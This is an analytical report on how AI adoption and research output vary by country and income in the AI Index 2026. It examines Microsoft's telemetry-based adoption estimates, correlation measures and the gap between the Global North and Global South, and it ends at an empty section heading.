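# The uneven geography of AI research and adoption in the AI Index 2026

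## What the AI Index 2026 measures and where its country figures come from

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces it under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. The project has tracked the field since 2017, according to *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of the new edition (Lynch, 2026). The 2026 edition is the ninth and came out on 13 April 2026. Its nine chapters range from research and development through the economy and education to public opinion (AIhub, *2026 AI Index Report released*, 2026).

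Most of the figures are for 2025, but the publication and patent counts stop at 2024. The adoption rates cover each half of 2025, and the counts of AI models come from a snapshot dated 12 February 2026. By late 2026, the adoption figures are about a year old and the publication figures nearly two.

The main geographic finding is that AI use rises with national income. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) reports adoption rates of 25% to 45% in most high-income economies, and lower rates in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Research output is more uneven. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) attributes 26.4% of AI publications in 2024 to East Asia and the Pacific and 0.83% to sub-Saharan Africa, a ratio of about 32 to one. Adoption in some countries is far from what their income would predict. The United Arab Emirates (64.0%) and Singapore (60.9%) lead the adoption ranking by a wide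 margin, while the United States, which attracts more private AI investment than all other countries combined, ranks 24th at 28.3%.

### Who supplies the numbers

Stanford's team collects most of this data from other organizations and processes it to varying degrees. It reproduces Microsoft's adoption rates unchanged. It takes a list of AI models from the research group Epoch AI and counts them by country. For publications and patents, it uses its own software to pick out the entries about AI from a large general catalogue. Mistakes in the adoption rates are therefore likely to be Microsoft's, while mistakes in the publication counts can come from the catalogue or from Stanford's sorting.

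The introduction to the full volume of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says that much AI data comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success, and presents the Index as an independent alternative. That description fits the Index's selection and analysis of data, but its inputs are less independent, since the entire country ranking of AI use comes from a company that sells AI products. The ranking is still worth using, but a second source would be useful wherever one exists.

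The table lists the country measures. It is based on the appendix to the full volume, the chapters on research and the economy, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), which contains the supercomputer count.

| Measure | Data from | What it counts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Microsoft | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in the period | An estimate scaled up from usage data, not a head count; one use weighs as much as daily use |
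| AI publications | OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work | Computer science works that a classifier labels as AI, by the authors' institutions | English-language work only; 39.3% of the 2024 total has no known country |
| AI patents | PATSTAT Global, the European Patent Office's database | Granted patents, one per invention, by the patent office that granted first | The office's country need not be the inventor's |
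| Notable AI models | Epoch AI | Models that Epoch AI lists for their performance, historical importance or citations | A hand-picked list, not a census |
| State-backed AI supercomputers | Epoch AI | Large computing clusters for AI in public or public-private ownership | No private clusters, which hold most of the world's capacity |
| Private investment | Quid, a data firm | Venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million | Misses state funds, above all China's |
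| AI authors and inventors | Zeki, a data firm | People with a record of AI research, datasets or models | Covers 21 countries and leaves out China |
| AI talent | LinkedIn, the professional network | Members who list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job | Self-reported profiles; few members in some countries |

Some of these gaps are large. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid records for China since 2013. In the talent data, Zeki has identified 658,000 people outside China, but the totals for the 21 countries in the Index add up to about 523,000, so roughly a fifth of them appear in no country's total.

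The gaps in the data also vary by region. Zeki's 21 countries include none in Africa. LinkedIn's sample of nearly 50 places includes only South Africa from sub-Saharan Africa and leaves out mainland China. Epoch AI keeps a second, wider list of all the AI models it can document. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this list has no sub-Saharan models, although researchers have built several for African languages, including AfriBERTa and EthioLLM. A country's absence from one of these charts often means that nobody collected the data, not that the figure is zero.

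The patent rule also distorts the country figures. The AI Index 2026 credits each patent to the office that first granted it. If an engineer in Bangalore invents something and their company obtains its first patent on it in the United States, the invention counts as American. The patent figures therefore show where companies seek protection, which only partly matches where the inventing happened.

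Region names also cover different countries in different charts. In the publication data, East Asia and the Pacific includes China. The supercomputer chart lists China separately, with 85 clusters, so the 27 under "East Asia and Pacific" are those of the region's other countries. "North America" includes the United States in the supercomputer chart but means only Canada in the chart of Epoch AI's wider model list.

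### How a paper becomes a count for a country

Stanford's team builds the publication figures itself from OpenAlex, which holds more than 260 million works. The 32-to-one gap depends on these figures. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* on the OECD's AI website describes OpenAlex as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, an earlier catalogue. OpenAlex's records cover journal articles, conference papers and workshop papers, with data on authors, their institutions and countries, fields of study and citations.

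The team takes only the works in this catalogue that OpenAlex classes as computer science. It then runs the CSO Classifier, a program that matches papers to a map of about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 belong to AI. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's full volume, the program first searches a paper's title and abstract, not the full text, for the exact names of topics. It then uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related terms lie close together, to find topics that the abstract describes in other words. Finally, it discards topics that fit badly with the rest and adds the broader fields to which the remaining ones belong. This procedure yields about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, or 40.9% of all computer science works in the catalogue.

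This broad definition of AI includes computer vision, robotics, logic and evolutionary computation. Only about 34,000 of the 258,000 works, or 13%, are labelled "generative AI". Microsoft's adoption rate covers the use of generative AI alone, so comparing it with a country's research share means comparing use of one branch of AI with research on the whole field.

In another respect the definition is narrow. It excludes a hospital team's paper on reading X-rays with a neural network if OpenAlex files it under medicine. Stanford's team counts AI papers in the natural sciences separately, using a different catalogue, Web of Science, so these counts are not included in the national and regional shares. Those shares would understate the AI research of a country whose researchers mostly apply AI to farming or health.

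The AI Index assigns papers to countries by their authors' affiliations. OpenAlex records the countries of the institutions that the authors name on the paper or, if none are listed, infers them from the authors' recent work. Each country linked to a paper gets one count, however many of the authors work there. In the Index's example, a paper has two authors at institutions in the United States and one in China, and each country gets one count. Under fractional counting, a common alternative, the United States would get two-thirds of the paper and China a third. Because the count is based on institutions rather than nationality, a Kenyan researcher at a university in Toronto adds to Canada's count.

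Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often co-author with researchers abroad, because a minor part in a paper counts as much as a leading one. It also means that counts add up to more than the number of papers. Stanford HAI applies the same rule to the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, and the ten countries and territories in its chart have 155 counts in total. The regional shares do add up to 100%, however, which suggests that each is a share of all counts rather than of all papers.

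The AI Index 2026 groups countries into the World Bank's seven regions. Australia falls in East Asia and the Pacific, and Mexico in Latin America and the Caribbean. A single country can dominate its region. India, for example, has 7.6% of AI publications, and South Asia as a whole has 8.3%.

### Totals, per-person figures and shares

Countries can rank differently on totals and on per-person figures from the same data. Zeki finds 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and about 9,980 in Switzerland, but Switzerland has more per 100,000 inhabitants, at 110.5 compared with 64.8. Totals are the right figures for judging how much a country can build or staff, though large countries will nearly always lead. The per-person figure is a better guide to how common AI authors and inventors are in a society.

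Very small countries can rank high on per-person measures with small totals. South Korea has the most AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, at 14.3, followed by Luxembourg at 12.3 and China at 7.0. (The chapter's text mistakenly prints these rates as percentages, but its chart does not.) Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so its rate represents only about 80 patents, compared with some 98,000 for China.

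The adoption rate is also a per-person figure, so a country can rank above another that has more users. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million inhabitants of all ages, so its rate of 64% amounts to at most about seven million users. The US rate of 28.3% amounts to around 60 million.

A country's share of the world total depends on other countries' figures as well as its own, so it can fall even when the country's own figure grows. Private AI investment in China grew by 32.2% in 2025, to $12.4 billion. Worldwide it grew by 127.5%, mostly because of the United States, so China's share fell from about 6.2% to 3.6%.

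### What a correlation shows

Stanford HAI reports a strong and statistically significant positive correlation between adoption rates and GDP per capita, which is a country's yearly economic output divided by its population and serves as a rough measure of average income. A correlation is a measure of how closely two quantities move together. The usual coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points on a chart lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and near 0 no straight line describes them. For incomes x and adoption rates y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

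r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If three invented countries have incomes of $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000 and AI adoption rates of 10%, 25% and 28%, the correlation coefficient r is 0.93, which is strong. Dividing all three adoption rates by ten leaves r unchanged, because r measures how tightly the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. A strong correlation between income and AI use therefore doesn't show how many percentage points higher adoption tends to be when income is $10,000 higher. Calling the correlation "statistically significant" adds only that chance alone would seldom produce so clear a pattern if the two were unrelated.

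This pattern does not establish that income causes AI use. It is implausible for now that AI use explains why some countries are richer, since Norway was rich long before chatbots existed. But rich countries also tend to have better internet connections, more office jobs and longer schooling, any of which could explain their higher AI use. The pattern is also based on national averages, so it cannot show whether richer people within a country use AI more than poorer people there. Nor does it hold for every country, since Denmark and the United States are both wealthy but fall below the trend line.

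## How closely AI use follows national income

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Stanford HAI cites, reports a correlation of 0.83 between adoption rates and GDP per capita, with odds of less than one in a million of getting such a result by chance. Stanford HAI's own text gives no coefficient. All five authors of the paper work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, which developed the adoption measure.

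The 0.83 is a Spearman coefficient, which differs from the r explained above. It compares two rankings of the same countries, one by income and one by adoption. If d is the difference between a country's two ranks, n is the number of countries and no two countries tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The Spearman coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three invented countries of the previous section have an r of 0.93 because their points do not lie on a straight line, but a Spearman coefficient of exactly 1 because the richer country always has the higher rate. The Spearman coefficient therefore suits a curved relationship like this one.

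Misra and colleagues fit a log-linear trend, y = a + b·ln(x), in which adoption (y) rises with the logarithm of income (x). Every doubling of income therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added six points, for example, a rise from $5,000 to $10,000 would add six, as would a rise from $40,000 to $80,000. An extra $5,000 thus raises predicted adoption much more in a poor country than in a rich one.

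The table below shows how big the differences are, using simple averages calculated from the same paper's country data. It covers the 108 economies with both a GDP figure and their own adoption estimate, and the rates are for the first half of 2025.

| GDP per capita | Economies | Average adoption rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 32 | 10.5% | Cambodia, 4.6% | Jordan, 25.4% |
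| $5,000 to $15,000 | 33 | 14.4% | Armenia, 6.2% | Jamaica, 22.2% |
| $15,000 to $40,000 | 23 | 23.3% | Romania, 15.3% | Spain, 39.7% |
| Over $40,000 | 20 | 36.3% | Finland, 25.6% | United Arab Emirates, 59.4% |

Average AI use rises with each income bracket, but the ranges overlap a good deal. Among the 20 economies with GDP per capita above $40,000, AI use is practically unrelated to income (Spearman correlation of −0.04). France has the lowest GDP per capita of the 20 and a usage rate of 40.9%, while Switzerland, the second richest, has a rate of 32.4%. Income is therefore a good predictor of the difference in AI use between rich and poor countries, but it predicts almost nothing about the order among the richest. A lack of money does not explain why the United States and Denmark fall below the trend line.

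Stanford HAI states that most high-income economies have AI adoption rates between 25% and 45%. The second-half figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) narrowly support this. Of the 43 economies with a GDP per capita above $15,000, 28 fall in that range, three are above it and twelve are below, including Japan, Greece and Kuwait at 19.1% each. Vietnam has a higher rate than those three, at 23.5%, with about an eighth of Japan's income per person.

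Misra and colleagues saw adoption levelling off at 25% to 40% in rich countries and suggested this might be a ceiling under current conditions. By the first quarter of 2026, Norway, Ireland and France had passed that range, at about 48% each, and 26 economies were above 30%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

The AI Index swaps the average rates of AI use for Europe and North America. It gives them as approximately 27% and 22%, respectively, but Misra and colleagues report 22% for Europe and Central Asia and 27% for North America. Microsoft's North America consists of the United States (28.3%) and Canada (35.0%), so its average cannot be 22%. The 27% and 22% figures are also from the first half of 2025, although the surrounding text uses second-half rates. The United States has about eight times as many working-age people as Canada, which gives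 a weighted North American average of roughly 27% for the first half and 29% for the second.

### How Microsoft estimates a country's rate

Microsoft bases the country rates on telemetry, the usage data that devices send back to the company, although Stanford HAI introduces them as "survey-based estimates". Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the data come from more than a billion Windows devices. The distinction matters because surveys suffer from faulty memories and unrepresentative samples, while the main risk with telemetry is in extrapolating from the people Microsoft can observe to those it cannot.

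Misra and colleagues summarise the calculation as a product of three numbers:

adoption rate = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

To estimate the share of Microsoft users who use AI, the team counts visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. It excludes people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. This seems to mean use of the Microsoft product that supplies the data, not use of AI, because the stated reason is that people who rarely use the product would lower the AI share.

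Many users also refuse to send diagnostic data, particularly in parts of Europe. Where a country's opt-in rate α is below the world average ᾱ, the team mixes the country's observed share γ with the world share γ̄:

adjusted share = γ · (α/ᾱ) + γ̄ · (1 − α/ᾱ)

For a country with half the average opt-in rate, half the estimate comes from its own users and half from the rest of the world. This blending steadies the estimates but pulls high-use countries down towards the average. The paper does not name the countries affected. If Denmark is one of them, the blending could account for part of its distance below the trend line.

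The team next measures device access. To get the total number of PCs and tablets, it divides the number of Windows devices active each month by Windows's share of the PC and tablet market, as estimated by the web analytics firm StatCounter. It then divides that total by the working-age population and rescales the ratio so that the least-equipped country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The result is a country's position on a scale, although the team labels it a share of the population in the formula.

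To include phones, the team multiplies the desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, again from StatCounter. It then subtracts the estimated number of people who use AI on both, assuming that using it on one device is unrelated to using it on the other.

An invented country with five million people of working age shows how the steps fit together:

- Of 400,000 Windows users who send data, 80,000 visit an AI service, so the observed share is 20%. The opt-in rate is above average and no blending takes place.
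- There are 1.6 million active Windows devices, and Windows has 80% of the market, so the country has 2 million PCs and tablets, or 0.4 per working-age person.
- The lowest ratio in the world is 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.75. The country is halfway between them, so its device factor is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.55.
- The desktop estimate is 20% × 0.55 = 11%.
- Mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, so the mobile estimate is 16.5%.
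- The overlap is 11% × 16.5%, or about 1.8%. The adoption rate is 11 + 16.5 − 1.8 = 25.7%, or about 1.3 million people.

If this country's users had opted in at half the world average rate, and the world share was 14%, the first step would give 17% instead of 20%, and the final rate would be 22.1%. Most of the 25.7% comes from the phone step, for which Microsoft has no observations of its own.

### Whether the method creates the link with income

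Computers cost money, so the device factor is bound to rise with national income, and it can vary tenfold. If 20% of computer users in every country used AI, the desktop estimate would still range from 2% in the least-equipped country to 20% in the best-equipped, and the published rates would correlate with income. The phone factor works in the other direction, since phones carry more of the web traffic in many poorer countries, but it may not cancel the effect.

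Microsoft also lists "internet penetration" among its adjustments, which would add a second link to income, but the formula in the technical paper has no such term. The paper and the later report give the same rates for the first half of 2025, so the phrase is probably a loose description of the device and phone adjustments.

The correlation between AI use and national income partly reflects an older difference in who owns a computer and who is online. It is still valid, since the measure is meant to cover the whole working-age population, including people who cannot use a chatbot because they have no device or connection. But it is not evidence that people in poorer countries are less interested in AI.

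Misra and colleagues divide each adoption rate by the share of people with internet access to estimate AI use among people who are online. In the 15 economies with the least access, among those with separate estimates, an average of 9% of the working-age population uses AI, compared with 17% across the wider set of 111 economies. Among people who are online, the average is higher in those 15 economies, at 23%, than elsewhere, at 20%. The adjustment raises Zambia's rate from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is access, not demand.

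The paper's own country table shows that this conclusion is too broad. Simple averages calculated from the table differ somewhat from those in the paper's text. Among internet users, the average rate of AI use is 18.4% in economies below $5,000 and 17.4% in those between $5,000 and $15,000, so use does not rise with income between these groups. It is 25.5% in the next group and 37.7% in economies above $40,000. Access can account for the gap between poor and middle-income countries, but internet users in the richest countries still use AI at about twice the rate of those in the poorest.

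Microsoft reports that AI use in early 2026 was 27.5% in the Global North, its group of broadly richer economies, and 15.4% in the Global South. Internet access was 90.1% and 65.7%, respectively. Dividing use by access gives about 30.5% of internet users in the North and 23.4% in the South, which narrows the gap from 12 points to seven.

Dividing a country's AI adoption rate by its share of people online multiplies any overestimate several times where few people have internet access. The calculation puts AI use at 66% of internet users in Uganda, ahead of the United Arab Emirates, because it divides an average for East Africa by Uganda's own very low internet access. People who are online in poor countries also tend to be richer and better educated than the rest of the population. Misra and colleagues accept that people who come online later may differ from early users in digital skills,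 which could slow the spread of AI.

A cleaner test would compare income with the observed share of Microsoft users who use AI, before any adjustment for devices or phones. The paper's country table omits that share, and until Microsoft publishes it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 0.83 comes from habits rather than hardware.

The method is weak at counting people who only have a phone. It includes them only through the traffic ratio, on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they divide their web use in general. In a country where few people own a computer, the estimate for the whole population therefore rests on a small and probably unusual group of PC users. The team also replaces any traffic ratio more than 1.8 times the regional average with that average, which lowers the estimate in the countries where phones dominate most. Misra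 and colleagues concede that these assumptions are hard to validate. They add that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, in which case the method subtracts too few of the people counted twice and the rates are slightly too high.

Microsoft says its data is also thin in some countries, including Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Russia's rate of 7.6% in the first half of 2025 is about half the average for its income group, and it is unclear how much of that gap reflects low use rather than missing data. Microsoft has too little data to estimate rates separately for 36 of the 147 economies, so it uses regional estimates instead. Twelve West African countries, including Niger and Nigeria, share a rate of 8.71%. Nearly all of the 36 are poor, so the data is weakest for the low-income countries on which the correlation most depends.

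Misra and colleagues offer two comparisons as validation. Their top five countries all rank in the top 20 of several other AI indices, but this is weak support because one of those indices, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures governments' readiness for AI, not how many people use it. They also compare their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as places with exceptionally high interest, which they say is in line with their telemetry. That is true of Pakistan, but their own table gives Sri Lanka a usage rate of 6.2%, or 12.0% of internet users, which is among the lowest anywhere. Either Sri Lankans search for ChatGPT without using it much, or the telemetry doesn't capture their use.

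The timing of shifts in the estimates is better evidence that the telemetry picks up real changes in use, at least within a country over time. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its free chatbot in January 2025, the estimate for China rose from 8% to 20%, while the US estimate stayed at about 25%.

### What other measures show

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a usage index by country. It takes no account of devices or internet access, so Microsoft's circularity problem does not arise. The definition is

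usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) measures a country's Claude use by dividing its share of conversations by its share of working-age people, so a country with 2% of conversations and 1% of working-age people scores 2. The data come from a random sample of a million conversations on Claude's website and app, covering free and Pro accounts. Among countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more use per person, an elasticity of 0.7. At that rate, a country with twice the GDP per working-age person has about 62% more use per person, since 2 to the power of 0.7 is 1.62.

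Claude use therefore also rises with income, and more steeply than Microsoft's adoption rates. The typical economy above $40,000 in the first table is about 22 times as rich as the typical one below $5,000. With an elasticity of 0.7, that gap implies nearly nine times as much Claude use, but Microsoft's average adoption rate is only 3.4 times as high. The next table shows Microsoft's rates for the second half of 2025 divided by its world rate of 16.3%, which makes them more comparable with the Claude scores, which are for August 2025.

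| Country | Adoption rate | Adoption rate ÷ world rate | Claude usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 36.1% | 2.21 | 7.00 |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 3.74 | 4.57 |
| Australia | 36.9% | 2.26 | 4.10 |
| New Zealand | 40.5% | 2.48 | 4.05 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 1.88 | 3.73 |
| United States | 28.3% | 1.74 | 3.62 |
| Canada | 35.0% | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 2.39 | 2.67 |
| France | 44.0% | 2.70 | 1.94 |
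| Japan | 19.1% | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| Germany | 28.6% | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Bolivia | 11.6% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Indonesia | 12.7% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| India | 15.7% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 9.3% | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Every rich country in the table is above the world level on both measures, and every poorer one is below it. The order of the rich countries differs a lot between the two measures. France has a much higher adoption rate than the United States but only about half the Claude score. Israel is 12th in Microsoft's ranking and first in Anthropic's. Kuwait is above the world level on Microsoft's measure but in the bottom quarter on Anthropic's, with a score of 0.36 or less.

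India's adoption rate is more than half that of the United States, but its Claude score is about a thirteenth of the American one. Much of this gap must come from what each measure counts. Microsoft estimates how many people use any of a long list of AI services. Anthropic counts conversations with one of them, Claude, so a programmer who uses it all day adds far more to the total than someone who tries it once. A country where many people use ChatGPT occasionally will score high on Microsoft's measure and low on Anthropic's. Anthropic's index is therefore better evidence of intensive use than of how many people use AI at all.

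Appel and colleagues suggest several reasons for the link with income, including internet connections, regulation, trust in AI and the number of people in office jobs. The pattern within the United States supports the explanation based on office jobs. Income explains less than half of the variation in Claude use among US states, while Anthropic (2026), in its January update, traces nearly two-thirds of that variation to the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations. If the same holds between countries, GDP per capita may partly be a proxy for the kind of work people do. Anthropic still describes uneven use worldwide as "well-explained by GDP per capita".

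Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project disputes that description. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026), Strauss split Anthropic's 114 countries into three equal groups by income and estimated an elasticity of 0.76 for the poorest group, 0.44 for the middle and 0.63 for the richest. When he let the relationship vary by group, the plausible range for the overall elasticity widened from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74.

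The wider range is a fair correction, and it makes 0.7 look less like a universal constant. But Strauss's further claim that middle-income countries are adopting AI "beyond what their income predicts" does not follow from these numbers. A lower elasticity means that AI use varies less with income within that group. For the group as a whole to use more AI than expected, its countries would have to lie above the trend line. The group also has a smaller share of the world's population than Strauss implies, because Anthropic has no data for China and he places India and Indonesia among the low-income countries.

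A third approach uses web traffic. According to Misra and colleagues, a 2024 study by World Bank researchers Yan Liu and He Wang ranked economies by visits to ChatGPT per internet user, using data from the analytics firm Semrush. It too linked use to economic strength. Singapore and Canada rank high, as they do in Microsoft's data, and the United States is among the leaders, as it is in Anthropic's data but not Microsoft's. Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis are at the very top, which Misra and colleagues attribute to a few heavy users in very small populations. That is plausible, but it cannot be checked against Microsoft's data, which have no separate estimate for any of the three. Microsoft's figure for Suriname, 8.3%, is an average that also covers Guyana, French Guiana and Venezuela.

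Asking people directly would avoid most of these problems, but Misra and colleagues found few comparable surveys outside the United States. The American evidence suggests that telemetry may undercount use. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which about 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in 2025, nearly twice Microsoft's 28.3% for almost the same age range. A similar shortfall everywhere would make the levels too low without changing the ranking. If the shortfall varies by country, the order among rich countries is much less certain than the broad difference between rich and poor, because only a few points separate many of the rich countries.

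## The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries

AI use grew by about a quarter in both richer and poorer countries between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In the Global North it rose from 22.9% of working-age people to 28.8%, and in the Global South from 13.1% to 16.2%. Because the North started from a higher rate, similar proportional growth widened the difference between the two groups from 9.8 percentage points to 12.6. Microsoft calls this a widening divide, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed.

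| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft. The last comes from press coverage of its second-quarter report, which appeared on 21 September 2026 according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) and a Chinese article, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), give the same rates for both groups. The Chinese article also repeats a first-quarter rate for the United Arab Emirates as if it were new, so the figures are worth checking.

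The table allows one. The world rate is an average of the two groups, weighted by population, so the three rates together imply the North's share of the world's working-age people:

North's share = (world rate − South's rate) / (North's rate − South's rate)

The four rows give population shares of 20.4%, 20.8%, 19.8% and 20.6%. A population share barely changes in a year, so a serious misprint in the second-quarter rates would probably have caused a larger change.

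By the same calculation, the South has roughly 68% of the world's AI users. Its rate of use is lower, but it has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people. It also accounts for about two-thirds of the users added since the first half of 2025.

Dividing countries into the Global North and Global South understates the gap between the richest and poorest countries. In data from Misra and colleagues, the average rate of AI use is 36.3% in the top income bracket and 10.5% in the bottom one, a gap of about 26 points. This gap is larger than the North-South gap partly because the bracket figures are simple averages, which give Norway as much weight as the United States. But the Global South also includes middle-income countries that raise its average because their rates are much higher than those of the poorest countries.

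### Difference and ratio

In May 2026 Microsoft described adoption in the North as "growing more than twice as fast" as in the South. This compares gains in percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when the North gained 2.8 points and the South gained 1.3. Relative to their starting levels, the North grew by 11.3% and the South by 9.2%, a much smaller difference. In the following quarter the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but the gap in adoption between them still widened in percentage points.

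Let N and S be the two adoption rates, and g the proportional growth of each over some period. The difference widens whenever

N · g(North) > S · g(South), or g(South) < (N/S) · g(North)

AI use in the North is about 1.79 times that in the South, so the South's percentage growth has to be about 1.79 times the North's to keep the difference from widening. In the second quarter of 2026, that would have required growth of 8.4% in the South. South growth between 4.7% and 8.4% would have lowered the ratio but still widened the difference.

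Writers often confuse absolute and relative differences in AI use. IT之家 gives the rise in world AI use as 1% in its headline, but the rise was one percentage point, or 5.6% of the previous rate. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI use in the North as "roughly double" that in the South, which overstates a ratio that has stayed between 1.75 and 1.79.

Small changes in the ratio mean little because Microsoft rounds its rates to one decimal place. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.74 to 1.76 for the second half of 2025, from 1.78 to 1.79 for the first quarter of 2026, and from 1.77 to 1.79 for the second quarter. The rise at the turn of the year is slightly too large for rounding to explain, but rounding could explain the dip that followed.

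Both measures have flaws when a technology is still spreading. The difference between the two groups started at zero, when neither had any users, and will return close to zero if nearly everyone ends up using AI, but it has to widen in between. A widening difference is therefore normal at this stage and doesn't by itself show that poorer countries have hit a new obstacle. The ratio can make the South appear to be catching up when it isn't, because it falls towards 1 as both groups approach saturation, even if the South stays the same number of years behind.

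Comparing odds avoids both problems. If a share p of people use AI, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of users for each non-user. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the North and South follow the same logistic curve, the standard S-curve, with the South a fixed time behind, the ratio of the North's odds to the South's stays constant. Calculated from the table, this odds ratio rises from 1.97 to 2.00, then to 2.08 and 2.09. By this measure, the South has fallen slightly further behind, mostly at the turn of the year.

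The South is roughly three years behind the North in AI use, if its latest quarterly growth continues. If it kept adding 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it would reach 22.9%, the North's rate in the first half of 2025, in the second half of 2028. If it instead kept growing by 5.2% a quarter, it would get there in early 2028. This estimate extrapolates from a single quarter, and one popular new product could make it wrong.

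### Half-years and quarters

The only clear change in the ratio coincides with Microsoft's switch from half-yearly to quarterly figures. Each row of the table covers the same months for the North and the South, so the difference and the ratio are still meaningful, but the speed of change from row to row is harder to judge.

Microsoft's published rates of generative AI use appear to be averages of monthly estimates. Misra and colleagues select the Microsoft users in their data month by month, and Microsoft labels a chart of the world and Japan as a three-month average. If the rates are monthly averages, a half-year figure isn't higher than a quarterly one simply because people had more time to try a chatbot once, although Microsoft's definition of a user as anyone who used generative AI in the period suggests it would be. The half-year figure does describe an earlier moment, roughly the midpoint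 of its period.

On that assumption, the figure for the second half of 2025 represents about the start of October, the one for the first quarter of 2026 mid-February, and the one for the second quarter mid-May. The gaps between them are four and a half months and three months. World AI use rose by about a third of a point a month in both intervals. Growth slowed from 0.62 to 0.43 points a month in the North, but only from 0.29 to 0.27 in the South. Treating the rows as evenly spaced would make growth in the North appear to fall by more than half.

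However, the labels leave it unclear which dates the rates describe. Misra and colleagues date their first-half 2025 figures to June, yet they pooled data going back to late 2024 for most of their analyses. Microsoft labels its first-quarter map "March 2026". If the rates are closer to end-of-period snapshots, the figures for the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are only three months apart, and growth in the North really did fall by more than half. The change over the whole span is safer to use than the change between any two neighbouring rows.

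### Fast growth from a low base

The same data are good evidence of rapid growth outside the rich world. Microsoft lists the 15 economies where the adoption rate grew most, in percentage terms, between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The list includes South Korea and Japan, but also Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos, Turkey, El Salvador, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia. The rate grew by about 25% or more in all 15.

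In January, Microsoft reported that the ten countries with the largest increases in the second half of 2025 were all high-income economies. The January and May rankings cover slightly different periods, but they differ mainly because the first used percentage points and the second used percentage growth.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Gain in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
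| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% | 3.3 | 36% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% | 1.1 | 25% |

AI use rose by the same number of percentage points in Norway and Thailand, so the gap between them stayed at about 36 points, but Norway's rate went from five times Thailand's to just under four times. AI use grew by a larger percentage in Cambodia than in the United States, yet Cambodia still fell about four points further behind. InfoQuest reports that Thailand's rate rose further, to 13.4%, in the second quarter of 2026.

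The fast growers are exceptions among poorer countries, and the South as a group is not yet catching up with the North. AI use in the South grew by 17.6% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 20.1% in the North. AI use must therefore have grown by well under 25% in many other poorer countries. Twelve of the 15 economies on the list are in Asia and none is in Africa.

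Small changes also produce large growth rates when the starting level is very low. Cambodia's 25% growth reflects a gain of about one percentage point. The list also includes Iran and Russia, although Microsoft's data for both are limited.

### Electricity, internet access and skills

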